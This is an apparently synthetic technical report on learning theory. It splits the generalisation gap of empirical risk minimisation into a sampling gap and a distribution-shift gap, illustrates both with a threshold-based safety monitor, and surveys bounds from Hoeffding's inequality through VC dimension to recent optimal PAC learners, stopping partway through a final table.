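# How sample size and distribution mismatch determine the generalisation gap of empirical risk minimisation

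## What empirical risk minimisation optimises and what it leaves out

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a principle of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples work on new cases. A learner using ERM starts with a fixed set of candidate rules and a finite set of examples with known answers, and picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on those examples. Spam filters and image classifiers are typically trained with some version of this procedure.

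A spam filter has to work on emails that arrive after training, and its error on them can be higher than its error on the training set for two reasons. First, the training set is finite, so the filter can fit patterns that occur in it only by chance. Second, the later emails may come from a different mix of senders and subjects, and even complete knowledge of the old mix would not determine the filter's error on the new one. The generalisation gap is the difference between error in use and error on the training set, and each of these reasons accounts for one part of it.

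The same split applies to monitors, which are classifiers that track a running system and flag states predicted to be unsafe. From here on, this report uses monitoring terms.

### States, labels, rules and loss

A state $x$ is the monitor's input at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed or the activations inside a language model. Its label $y$ is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A rule $h$ predicts the label as $h(x)$, and a loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad that prediction is. The simplest, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Neural networks are usually trained on a smoother substitute such as the logistic loss, which is larger the more confident a wrong prediction is.

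The choice of loss already leaves something out. Zero-one loss gives a miss (an unsafe state that the monitor fails to flag) the same weight as a false alarm, and few operators of a monitor would consider the two equally bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, makes the general point that a loss rarely captures every property people care about.

The learner also needs a class of rules $\mathcal{H}$ to choose from, such as all linear rules, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all networks with a given architecture. Someone has to fix this class before looking at the data, and it cannot be too rich. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates why with points drawn uniformly from a region of area 2, where the correct label is 1 inside an inner square of area 1 and 0 outside it. Suppose a rule memorises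 the sample, returning the stored label for any point it has seen and 0 for every other point. It makes no errors on the sample, so ERM may well select it if the class contains it. On new points it is wrong half the time, however large the sample.

### Three risks

The monitor learns from labelled states drawn from the training distribution $P$. The states it receives in use, together with their true labels, follow the deployment distribution $Q$. The training sample $S$ consists of $n$ independent draws $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$ from $P$. Every rule has three risks, one on $S$, one under $P$ and one under $Q$.

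Its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

$$\hat{R}_S(h) = \frac{\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \ell(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

Its population risk is its expected loss on a fresh state from the training distribution:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

Its deployment risk is its expected loss on a state from the deployment distribution:

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

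With the zero-one loss, all three risks are error rates. The empirical risk is the fraction of the sample that the rule gets wrong, and the other two are the probabilities that it gets a new state wrong under $P$ and under $Q$.

Classical theory mostly works with only empirical risk and population risk. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik's early statement of the ERM principle, assumes that all data come from one "fixed but unknown" distribution, so low population risk is the whole goal. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) observes that most machine learning research made the same assumption, and then drops it. Its example is a spam filter that is trained on mail from a group of current users and then used for a new user, whose mail has its own distribution. The paper's source error is the population risk, and its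 target error is the deployment risk.

### What ERM computes, and why

ERM returns a rule $\hat{h}$ with the lowest empirical risk in the class:

$$\hat{h} \in \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{R}_S(h).$$

The learner wants low population risk. Vapnik justifies minimising the empirical risk instead on the grounds that computing population risk requires knowing $P$, and the learner's only information about $P$ is the sample. Methods such as least squares and maximum likelihood are special cases of this principle.

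When $Q$ differs from $P$, even a rule that minimises the population risk in the training domain is not optimised for the domain where it is tested, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out. The user of a monitor wants low deployment risk, but ERM minimises empirical risk, which stands in for population risk in the training domain, which in turn stands in for deployment risk.

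Rosasco's lecture slides, *Learning bounds for ERM*, show that if a rule is fixed before seeing the sample, its empirical risk equals its population risk on average over samples. But ERM chooses its rule because it did well on the sample, so the rule's empirical risk tends to underestimate its population risk. Similarly, the best score among a hundred people guessing coin flips overstates that person's talent. The usual remedy is to hold some labelled states back from training and measure the error on those. This gives an unbiased estimate of the population risk, but it doesn't account for $Q$ if the held-back states also came from $P$.

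ERM also doesn't specify which rule to choose when many share the lowest empirical risk. The course notes *Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2025) treat the choice as arbitrary, and under $P$ it may not matter. Sutherland's example is a linear model whose inputs include a person's height in both metres and inches. The model can put its weight on either column and make identical predictions, so no amount of data from $P$ can distinguish the two versions. On a different distribution, their predictions can differ greatly, for example if a fault corrupts the inches column.

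### The identity

Subtract the empirical risk of a rule from its deployment risk, then add and subtract the population risk in between:

$$\underbrace{R_Q(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}_S(\hat{h})}_{\text{generalisation gap}} = \underbrace{\big[R_P(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}_S(\hat{h})\big]}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{\big[R_Q(\hat{h}) - R_P(\hat{h})\big]}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

The generalisation gap is exactly the sum of the sampling gap and the shift gap. This holds for any class, loss and pair of distributions, and for any rule, whether or not ERM produced it. Suppose a monitor errs on 2% of its training sample, 5% of fresh states from $P$ and 12% of states in deployment. The sampling gap is 3 percentage points, the shift gap is 7, and the generalisation gap is their sum, 10. If the deployment error were instead 4%, the shift gap would be −1 and would offset part of the sampling gap.

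The decomposition is an identity, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it is useful because different factors control its two terms. The sampling gap depends on the sample size $n$ and on the capacity, or richness, of the class, and it shrinks as $n$ grows at rates that theory can determine. The shift gap of a given rule does not depend on $n$, so more data can change the shift gap only by changing which rule ERM selects.

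Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a split of this kind in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, copying the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. The team divided the drop into three parts: random sampling error, a "distribution gap" between the old and new sources of images, and an "adaptivity gap" from years of tuning models against the old test sets. Sampling error was far too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could move a measured accuracy by only about one point either way at 95% confidence. An adaptivity gap should have hurt the newest models most, yet the models with the best original scores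 tended to lose less. This left the distribution gap as the remaining explanation. The argument by elimination is persuasive, although the team could not separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for any single model. It means that even a deliberate imitation of $P$ can produce a noticeably different $Q$.

The split has since become routine. *HyCOP* (2026), a paper on learning to solve partial differential equations, states the same two differences and adds a third for optimisation. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves a bound for ERM that separates the shift terms from a statistical term that falls with sample size.

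Terminology varies between texts. Many, including Rosasco's slides, use "generalisation gap" for the sampling gap alone, which makes sense if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it for the difference in expected risk between two distributions, which is the shift gap alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "generalization error" for the population risk itself. Below, "generalisation gap" always means the sum of the sampling gap and the shift gap.

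### Errors that are not gaps

Another well-known decomposition looks similar and answers a different question: how far a learned rule falls short of the best possible one. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the standard version. Let $h^*$ be the best rule of any kind under $P$, let $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ be the best rule in the class, let $\hat{h}$ be the exact ERM rule, and let $\tilde{h}$ be the rule that the training run actually returned. Then

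$$R_P(\tilde{h}) - R_P(h^*) = \underbrace{R_P(h_{\mathcal{H}}) - R_P(h^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R_P(\hat{h}) - R_P(h_{\mathcal{H}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R_P(\tilde{h}) - R_P(\hat{h})}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

(Bottou and Bousquet average each term over random training samples.)

Approximation error arises because even the best rule in the class is imperfect. Enlarging the class reduces this error, but collecting more data does not. Estimation error arises because ERM works from a finite sample and so does not find that best rule. It tends to rise with the richness of the class and fall with the number of examples. Optimisation error arises when training stops before reaching the minimum of the empirical risk. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the limiting resource, a less precise minimisation can free enough time to process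 more examples and lower the total error.

Each of these errors compares two rules under one distribution. The sampling gap and the shift gap each take one rule and compare its loss in two places. (Usage varies here too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define approximation error as the whole risk of the best rule in the class, so theirs includes the errors that no rule could avoid because the state does not fully determine the label.)

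Estimation error and the sampling gap are nonetheless close relatives, by an argument that both Sutherland and Rosasco give. Write the estimation error as

$$\big[R_P(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}_S(\hat{h})\big] + \big[\hat{R}_S(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}_S(h_{\mathcal{H}})\big] + \big[\hat{R}_S(h_{\mathcal{H}}) - R_P(h_{\mathcal{H}})\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat{h}$ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. The last bracket is zero on average, because $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ does not depend on the sample. The remaining bracket is the sampling gap, so the average estimation error is at most the average sampling gap. Since estimation error is never negative, the sampling gap of an ERM rule cannot be negative on average, which proves the coin-guessing effect seen earlier.

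A predictor can have a small generalisation gap and still have a high risk. For example, if 20% of states are unsafe both in training and in use, a monitor that never flags anything has an error of about 20% on the sample and 20% in use. Its generalisation gap is close to zero, but it misses every unsafe state. Sutherland's notes contain a less artificial example, in which ERM fits polynomials of increasing degree to a few noisy points from a cubic curve. The figures are mean squared errors.

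| Degree of polynomial | Training error | Test error | Test minus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.22 | −0.49 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 3.08 | 3.01 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 778,473.09 | 778,473.09 |

The straight line has a negative gap, but its test error is more than three times that of the cubic because it cannot follow the curve, which makes its approximation error large. The polynomial of degree 14 can represent the true curve exactly, so its approximation error is zero, but it is still useless on test data. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would select the straight line, while choosing by training error would select degree 14.

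### A monitor with one threshold

One small example is enough to make both gaps computable by hand. A state is a single number between 0 and 1. In training, states are uniformly distributed over that range, and a state is unsafe exactly when it is 0.8 or higher. The monitor flags everything from a threshold $t$ upward:

$$h_t(x) = 1 \text{ if } x \ge t, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The class contains one such rule for every $t$ between 0 and 1. It is the mirror image of a class that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use to show that ERM can learn when the set of rules is infinite.

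Suppose the sample holds the ten states 0.05, 0.17, 0.22, 0.38, 0.41, 0.56, 0.63, 0.77, 0.86 and 0.94, and the last two are labelled "unsafe". Any threshold above 0.77 and up to 0.86 separates the labels perfectly, so ERM may return any of them. Let ERM always choose the lowest state labelled unsafe as its threshold $\hat{t}$, which here is 0.86. This is the least cautious choice, and it keeps the arithmetic simple. If a sample contains no unsafe state, set $\hat{t} = 1$; the monitor then flags practically nothing.

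The training error is always zero. Since $\hat{t}$ can never fall below 0.8, the monitor never flags a safe state. It errs only by missing unsafe states between 0.8 and $\hat{t}$. When $\hat{t} = 0.86$, these make up 6% of all training-distribution states and 30% of the unsafe ones.

The example also has no approximation error, because the correct rule, $t = 0.8$, belongs to the class, and no optimisation error, because the lowest unsafe state in a list is easy to find exactly. The population risk, the estimation error and the sampling gap all equal $\hat{t} - 0.8$. If the boundary between safe and unsafe stays at 0.8 in deployment, the deployment risk is the probability that $Q$ assigns to the strip, and the shift gap is that probability minus $(\hat{t} - 0.8)$.

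## How the gap shrinks as the sample grows

The sampling gap depends on how many states are in the sample and how many rules ERM could choose from. In the simplest case, there is only one rule.

### One rule, fixed in advance

Suppose an engineer chooses a monitor $h$ before collecting any data, then counts its errors on $n$ independent states from $P$. The loss on each state is 1 with probability $R_P(h)$ and 0 otherwise. The empirical risk is the average of these $n$ losses, so its standard deviation is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 5 percentage points when $n = 100$.

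Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives a guarantee that holds for every $n$ and for any loss between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\big(|R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Let $\delta$ be the probability of a misleading sample that the engineer is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an error bar. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

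$$|R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 states and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the error bar is $\sqrt{3.69/200}$, or about 0.14. A monitor that errs on 30 of the 100 states therefore has a population risk between 16% and 44%.

Lecture notes from UMass point out that, in this formula, improving accuracy takes many more samples than raising confidence. An error bar ten times narrower requires 100 times as many samples, because $n$ is under a square root. Confidence enters only through a logarithm, so going from 95% to 99.9999% at the same $n$ only doubles the error bar, to 0.27.

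The inequality holds only if the draws are independent, and consecutive readings from one running system are not (see a later section). The rule must also not depend on the sample, but ERM chooses its rule by minimising the average loss on that sample.

### Why the selected rule looks better than it is

If the labels of 100 states are coin flips and ERM chooses among 1,000 rules that also guess at random, every rule errs on 50% of new cases, and no data can improve on that. The rules' error rates on the sample differ by chance. Each rule has a slightly less than one in a thousand chance of getting 34 or fewer of the 100 labels wrong, so typically about one of the 1,000 rules does. ERM picks the rule with the fewest errors on the sample, which errs on about 34% of the sample and 50% of new cases. The sampling gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from this selection.

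An exercise by Abu-Mostafa (2012) isolates the cause. Students simulate 1,000 fair coins, flip each ten times, and record the share of heads for three of them: the first coin, a coin picked at random, and the coin with the fewest heads. Over many repetitions, the first two average 50% heads, and their spread obeys Hoeffding's inequality. The third averages about 4%, although it is as fair as the others. The error comes from using the same flips to choose the coin and to measure it, not from having many coins to choose from, since the randomly picked coin shows no such error.

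With 10,000 coin-flip labels instead of 100, the best-fitting of the 1,000 rules gets about 48.4% of them wrong, so the gap falls from 16 percentage points to 1.6.

### A guarantee for every rule at once

The remedy is an error bar wide enough to cover all the rules in the class simultaneously. It then covers whichever rule ERM selects, no matter how ERM came to select it. Franc (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization*, a set of lecture slides, derives it in three steps for a class with finitely many rules:

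1. Some rule in the class has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more exactly when the first rule does, or the second does, and so on through the class.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds however the events overlap.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits each term of the sum to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so the total is at most $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of rules.

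Setting this total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all rules $h$ in the class together,

$$|R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 rules at 95% confidence, the error bar is 0.23 at $n = 100$ and 0.023 at $n = 10{,}000$. The lucky rule above has a gap of 0.16, which is within the error bar for $n = 100$.

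The bound on the gap depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. Increasing the number from a thousand to a million raises the bound at $n = 100$ from 0.23 to 0.30. Franc's example is a class of 60 thresholds on a single measurement. Keeping every gap within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 390 examples for this class and 185 for a single fixed rule.

Control over all gaps also limits how far ERM can fall short of the best rule in the class. Suppose every gap is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ again be the rule with the lowest population risk. Then

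$$R_P(\hat{h}) \le \hat{R}_S(\hat{h}) + \varepsilon \le \hat{R}_S(h_{\mathcal{H}}) + \varepsilon \le R_P(h_{\mathcal{H}}) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps each apply the error bar to one of the two rules. The middle step holds because ERM chose $\hat{h}$ to minimise empirical risk. The difference $R_P(\hat{h}) - R_P(h_{\mathcal{H}})$ is the estimation error from the previous section, also called excess risk, and it is at most $2\varepsilon$. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 states, ERM returns a rule within 4.6 percentage points of the best one, with 95% confidence. Learning theorists call such guarantees "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$.

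### Classes with infinitely many rules

The threshold monitor has one rule for every number between 0 and 1, so $|\mathcal{H}|$ is infinite and the union bound is useless. The bound counts every rule separately, even when two rules are nearly identical. Thresholds of 0.500 and 0.501, for example, disagree on only 0.1% of states and will almost certainly make the same errors on a small sample. The relevant count is the number of different ways the class can label the sample. Of the $2^n$ possible labellings of $n$ distinct points, thresholds can produce only $n+1$, one for each place where the flagged points can begin.

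A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, after Vapnik and his collaborator Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size $d$ of the largest set that the class shatters. Three small cases show how it works:

- **Thresholds** have VC dimension 1. A threshold can flag a single point or leave it alone, but with two points it can never flag the lower one and spare the higher one.
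- **Intervals**, which flag everything between two cut-offs, have VC dimension 2. With three points, no interval can flag the outer two and spare the middle one.
- **Straight lines in the plane**, which flag everything on one side, have VC dimension 3. They shatter the corners of a triangle. With the four corners of a square, no line puts one diagonal pair on one side and the other pair on the other, and every other arrangement of four points has a labelling that fails in a similar way.

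A finite VC dimension keeps the number of labellings small. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings of $n$ points when $n \ge d$. For $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is at most about $2 \times 10^{24}$ of the roughly $10^{301}$ possible labellings.

One obstacle remains before this count can take the place of $|\mathcal{H}|$: the population risk depends on all states, including those outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis removed it with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If a rule's population risk is far from its error on the first sample, its error on the second sample will probably be far from it too. It is therefore enough to compare the two samples, and on their $2n$ points the class has only finitely many labellings. The resulting error bar is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(n/d)/n}$. A finer argument, which groups similar rules together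 instead of counting each labelling separately, removes the logarithm. As Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, recount, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This guarantee holds for every distribution $P$. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither ERM nor any other method has such a guarantee. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) trace this all-or-nothing result to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974). The memorising rules from the previous section form a class with infinite VC dimension, and Franc shows that ERM can return one of them even when the class also contains the best possible rule.

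The VC dimension describes the worst distribution. Rademacher complexity is a measure of capacity that takes account of the actual $P$. It records how well the losses of some rule in the class can line up with pure noise. Let $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Then

$$\mathfrak{R}_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1\,\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \sigma_n\,\ell(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}\Big].$$

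Rosasco proves that the largest value of $R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)$ over the class is, on average, at most $2\mathfrak{R}_n$. The proof again replaces the population risk with the empirical risk on a second sample. Since both samples come from $P$, swapping the $i$-th state of one with the $i$-th state of the other doesn't change the expected value. The random signs represent these swaps, and the factor of 2 appears because each sample contributes one copy of $\mathfrak{R}_n$.

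For zero-one loss, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ equals one half minus the lowest error rate that the class can reach, on average, when coin flips replace the labels. The 1,000 guessing rules reach 34% on 100 such labels, so their Rademacher complexity is 0.16. Thresholds reach only about 42.5%, which gives 0.075. By this measure, the infinite class of thresholds is less than half as rich as the 1,000 unrelated rules, and its average worst gap at $n = 100$ is at most 0.15. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of one half, which makes the bound 1 and therefore uninformative. This is the case for large neural networks, which the next section covers.

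Rademacher complexity can also be small for a class with very many parameters. Rosasco's example is the class of networks with one hidden layer, where the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most $\gamma$, each hidden unit has a weight vector of length 1, and no input is longer than $\kappa$. The complexity of this class is at most $\gamma\sqrt{\kappa^2+1}/\sqrt{n}$, so the resulting limit on the gap depends on the size of the weights rather than the number of hidden units.

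### Fast and slow rates

All the error bars so far shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If some rule in the class has a population risk of zero, ERM's error shrinks faster, roughly like $1/n$. Learning theorists call this the realisable case, and they call the general case, which doesn't assume such a rule exists, the agnostic case.

The reason is that a perfect rule makes no errors on any sample, so ERM also returns a rule with no errors on the sample. A bad rule with a population risk above $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ independent states without an error with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. By the union bound, the probability that any bad rule gets through is at most $|\mathcal{H}|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

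$$R_P(\hat{h}) \le \frac{\ln(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 1,000 rules at 95% confidence, this bound is 0.099 at $n = 100$ and 0.00099 at $n = 10{,}000$. Multiplying the sample size by 100 now divides it by 100 instead of by 10.

When no candidate is perfect, a single error no longer rules one out, and ERM has to compare noisy error rates. Consider two monitors that disagree on every state, one with a risk of 49% and the other with a risk of 51%. With 100 states, ERM picks the worse one about 42% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With 10,000 states, it does so about 2% of the time. The noise in a measured error rate near one half is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so ERM cannot reliably detect smaller differences.

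Between these extremes, the noise depends on how often the rules err, and it is small when errors are rare. Notes from MIT compare Hoeffding's inequality with the Chernoff bounds, which take the error rate into account. For a fixed rule that errs on 1% of states, with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows the measured rate to exceed the true one by up to 1.2 percentage points, while the corresponding Chernoff bound allows up to 0.3.

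A bound for ERM that Hanneke and colleagues derive from earlier work joins the two regimes. Let $\tau$ be the population risk of the best rule in the class. Up to constants, the excess risk of ERM is at most

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{n}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\ln\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)}}_{\text{slow term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\ln\frac{n}{d}\Big)}_{\text{fast term}}.$$

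If $\tau = 0$, the slow term vanishes and only the fast one remains. If $\tau$ is small but positive, the fast term dominates at first, and the slow term dominates once $n$ is well above $d/\tau$. For a class of VC dimension 10 whose best rule errs on 1% of states, the change comes at around 1,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learning curve that falls steeply at the start can therefore flatten later, and extrapolating from its early part would be too optimistic.

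A class may lack a perfect rule because the labels are noisy, so that the same state is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe, or because the labels follow a fixed pattern that no rule in the class can express. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study the second case in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. They show that a rate close to $1/n$ is still attainable if no two rules in the class disagree on more than some finite number $K$ of states. Their method combines ERM with memorising the labels in the sample. Since labels never change, a memorised label is always right, and uncertainty remains only about states that the sample missed. The number of samples needed grows like the cube root of $K$. For classes without such a limit, such as thresholds on a continuous range, where any two different thresholds disagree on infinitely many states, the slow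 rate persists even though the labels contain no noise.

### The sampling error of the threshold monitor

In the running example the correct threshold, 0.8, belongs to the class and the labels contain no noise, so the fast rate applies. Here it is possible to go beyond bounds and compute the error exactly. The learned threshold $\hat{t}$ is the lowest unsafe state in the sample, and the population risk, which also equals the sampling gap, is $\hat{t} - 0.8$. This exceeds a value $s$ below 0.2 only if none of the $n$ states falls between 0.8 and $0.8 + s$. Each state avoids that strip with probability $1-s$, so

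$$\Pr(\hat{t} - 0.8 > s) = (1-s)^n.$$

Adding up these probabilities over all $s$ from 0 to 0.2 gives the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{t} - 0.8] = \int_0^{0.2}(1-s)^n\,ds = \frac{1 - 0.8^{\,n+1}}{n+1} \approx \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 99 states, the expected error is 1%. Solving $(1-s)^{99} = 0.05$ gives an upper limit on the error of $s \approx 0.03$, with 95% confidence. For $n$ states, this limit is about $3/n$.

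| Sample size | Expected error | Error limit at 95% confidence | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 20% | 42% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

The last column is the share of unsafe states that the monitor fails to flag. It is five times the error because only a fifth of all states are unsafe and every error is a miss. If unsafe states were rarer, the same error would mean a higher miss rate. The 20% in the first row reflects the roughly 11% chance that a sample of ten states includes no unsafe ones, in which case the monitor flags almost nothing.

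The general bounds are far above these figures. At $n = 99$, the Rademacher bound on the average gap is 0.15, while the true average is 0.01. Most of the difference arises because the bound covers every threshold in the class and any labels, while ERM here only returns thresholds that fit the sample perfectly.

The choice among thresholds with zero empirical risk matters to the operator. Placing the threshold halfway between the highest safe state and the lowest unsafe state in the sample halves the expected error to about $1/(2(n+1))$, split equally between misses and false alarms. Placing it just above the highest safe state brings the expected error back to about $1/(n+1)$, but all errors under $P$ are then false alarms rather than misses. All three versions are ERM, and the zero-one loss provides no basis for preferring the safest one because it counts misses and false alarms equally.

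### Whether ERM is the best use of a sample

In the realisable case, the bound for ERM contains a factor of $\ln(n/d)$ that does not appear in the best possible rate, $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, credit Auer and Ortner (2007) with showing that this extra factor is unavoidable in general.

A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are 190 equally likely states, all of them safe, and the class contains the rule "never flag" and the 190 rules that flag exactly one state. A sample of 1,000 states misses at least one of the 190 roughly 60% of the time. A rule that flags a missed state makes no errors on the sample, so ERM may return it. Its risk is $1/190$, or 0.53%, more than five times $1/n$. In general, a sample of size $n$ can easily miss a state whose probability is about $\ln(n)/n$, if there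 are enough such states.

Breaking ties in favour of "never flag" would solve the problem here, but for some other classes no tie-breaking helps. Hanneke and colleagues note that the logarithm affects every proper learner, which is a method that must return a rule from the class. Removing it requires a method that can combine rules into one outside the class. Finding such a method was an open problem for decades. Hanneke solved it in 2016 by taking a vote among many ERM rules trained on carefully chosen overlapping parts of the sample.

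Three rules turn out to be enough. Split the sample into three equal parts, run ERM on each, and let the three resulting rules vote. The vote goes wrong only where at least two of them err. In the example with 190 states, two of the rules would have to flag the same missed state. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that this method attains the optimal expected error, which a single ERM rule provably cannot. They conjectured that it is also optimal with high probability, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved it. Their bound is

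$$10^7 \cdot \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Because the constant is ten million, the bound for $d = 1$ and 95% confidence falls below 100% only after about 40 million samples. The theorem shows how the error scales, but it is little guide to whether voting helps at realistic sample sizes. Voting makes the threshold monitor worse. A majority vote among three thresholds is the same as using the middle one, and each comes from only a third of the data. With 99 states, the expected error rises from 1% to about 2.5%. Voting can't improve the scaling either, because the error for thresholds doesn't have the extra logarithm that voting removes.

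In the agnostic case, ERM's excess risk of order $\sqrt{(d + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$ matches a lower bound that applies to every method, but that bound comes from problems where even the best rule errs often. Hanneke and colleagues proved that when the comparison also takes into account the risk $\tau$ of the best rule, ERM, like any other proper learner, can be worse than optimal by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}$.

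Their proof relies on the same selection effect as the 1,000 guessing rules. All states are safe, there are about $d/\tau$ of them, and each rule in the class wrongly flags exactly $d$. The distribution makes $d$ of the states slightly rarer than the rest, so the best rule flags those. A learner that has to return a rule from the class can do no better than flag the $d$ states that appear least often in the sample. With so many states, some of the common ones look rare by chance, and the learner flags them.

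The factor is about 2.1 for $\tau = 1\%$ and about 3 for $\tau = 0.01\%$. Since the slow term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, offsetting a factor of 2.1 takes about 4.6 times as many samples. This worst-case figure ignores constants, but it is large enough to matter where labels are expensive.

Hanneke and colleagues also gave the first algorithm that provably beats ERM in this setting. It looks for pairs of near-optimal rules that disagree on many states. If there are none, the near-optimal rules are so similar that the selection effect is weak and ERM is good enough. If there is such a pair, exactly one of the two rules is wrong on each state where they disagree. These states account for a good part of the two rules' errors, so the remaining states are easier to classify. The algorithm sets the disputed states aside, repeats the search on the rest, and then trains one rule for each group. It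 is optimal except when $\tau$ is very small.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, closed the remaining gap. Let $r = (d + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, the best possible rate in the realisable case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk of their method is at most

$$7 \cdot 10^8\left(\sqrt{\tau r} + r\right).$$

No method can improve on this expression by more than a constant factor, at any value of $\tau$. The algorithm predicts one hidden label from all the others in a way that keeps its total number of errors close to that of the best rule in the class. It does this on growing portions of the data and averages the predictions, then uses a fresh third of the sample to choose the cut-off that turns the average into a yes or no. The constant is even larger than in the bound for voting. With $\tau = 0$, $d = 1$ and 95% confidence, the bound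 gives no useful guarantee until the sample reaches almost three billion states. These results show that ERM is not optimal in theory, but they do not yet give someone building a monitor a reason to replace it.

### Rates for a fixed distribution

Every rate so far has to hold for the worst distribution at each sample size. In the example with risks of 49% and 51%, ERM was unreliable at 10,000 states, but with 100,000 it picks the worse monitor less than once in a billion trials. For the problem to stay hard, the two risks would have to move closer together as the sample grows. In practice the distribution is fixed, so a monitor's error can fall much faster than the worst-case rates suggest.

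Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, determined what ERM can achieve in this sense. There are only three possibilities for its expected excess risk, apart from trivial classes:

- If the class is finite, the excess risk falls exponentially, like $e^{-n}$.
- If the class is infinite but has a finite VC dimension, the excess risk falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, written $o(n^{-1/2})$, though the improvement may be arbitrarily slight.
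- If the VC dimension is infinite, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

In the realisable case the middle group splits in two. The earlier paper by Hanneke and Xu shows that ERM then converges either like $1/n$ or like $\ln(n)/n$, depending on the structure of the class. Hanneke and Moran worked out the best rates that any method can reach in the agnostic case, extending earlier work by Bousquet and others on the realisable one. Applied to four simple classes, the results look like this:

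| Class | ERM, realisable | Best method, realisable | ERM, agnostic | Best method, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class (three or more rules) | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ | $e^{-n}$ |
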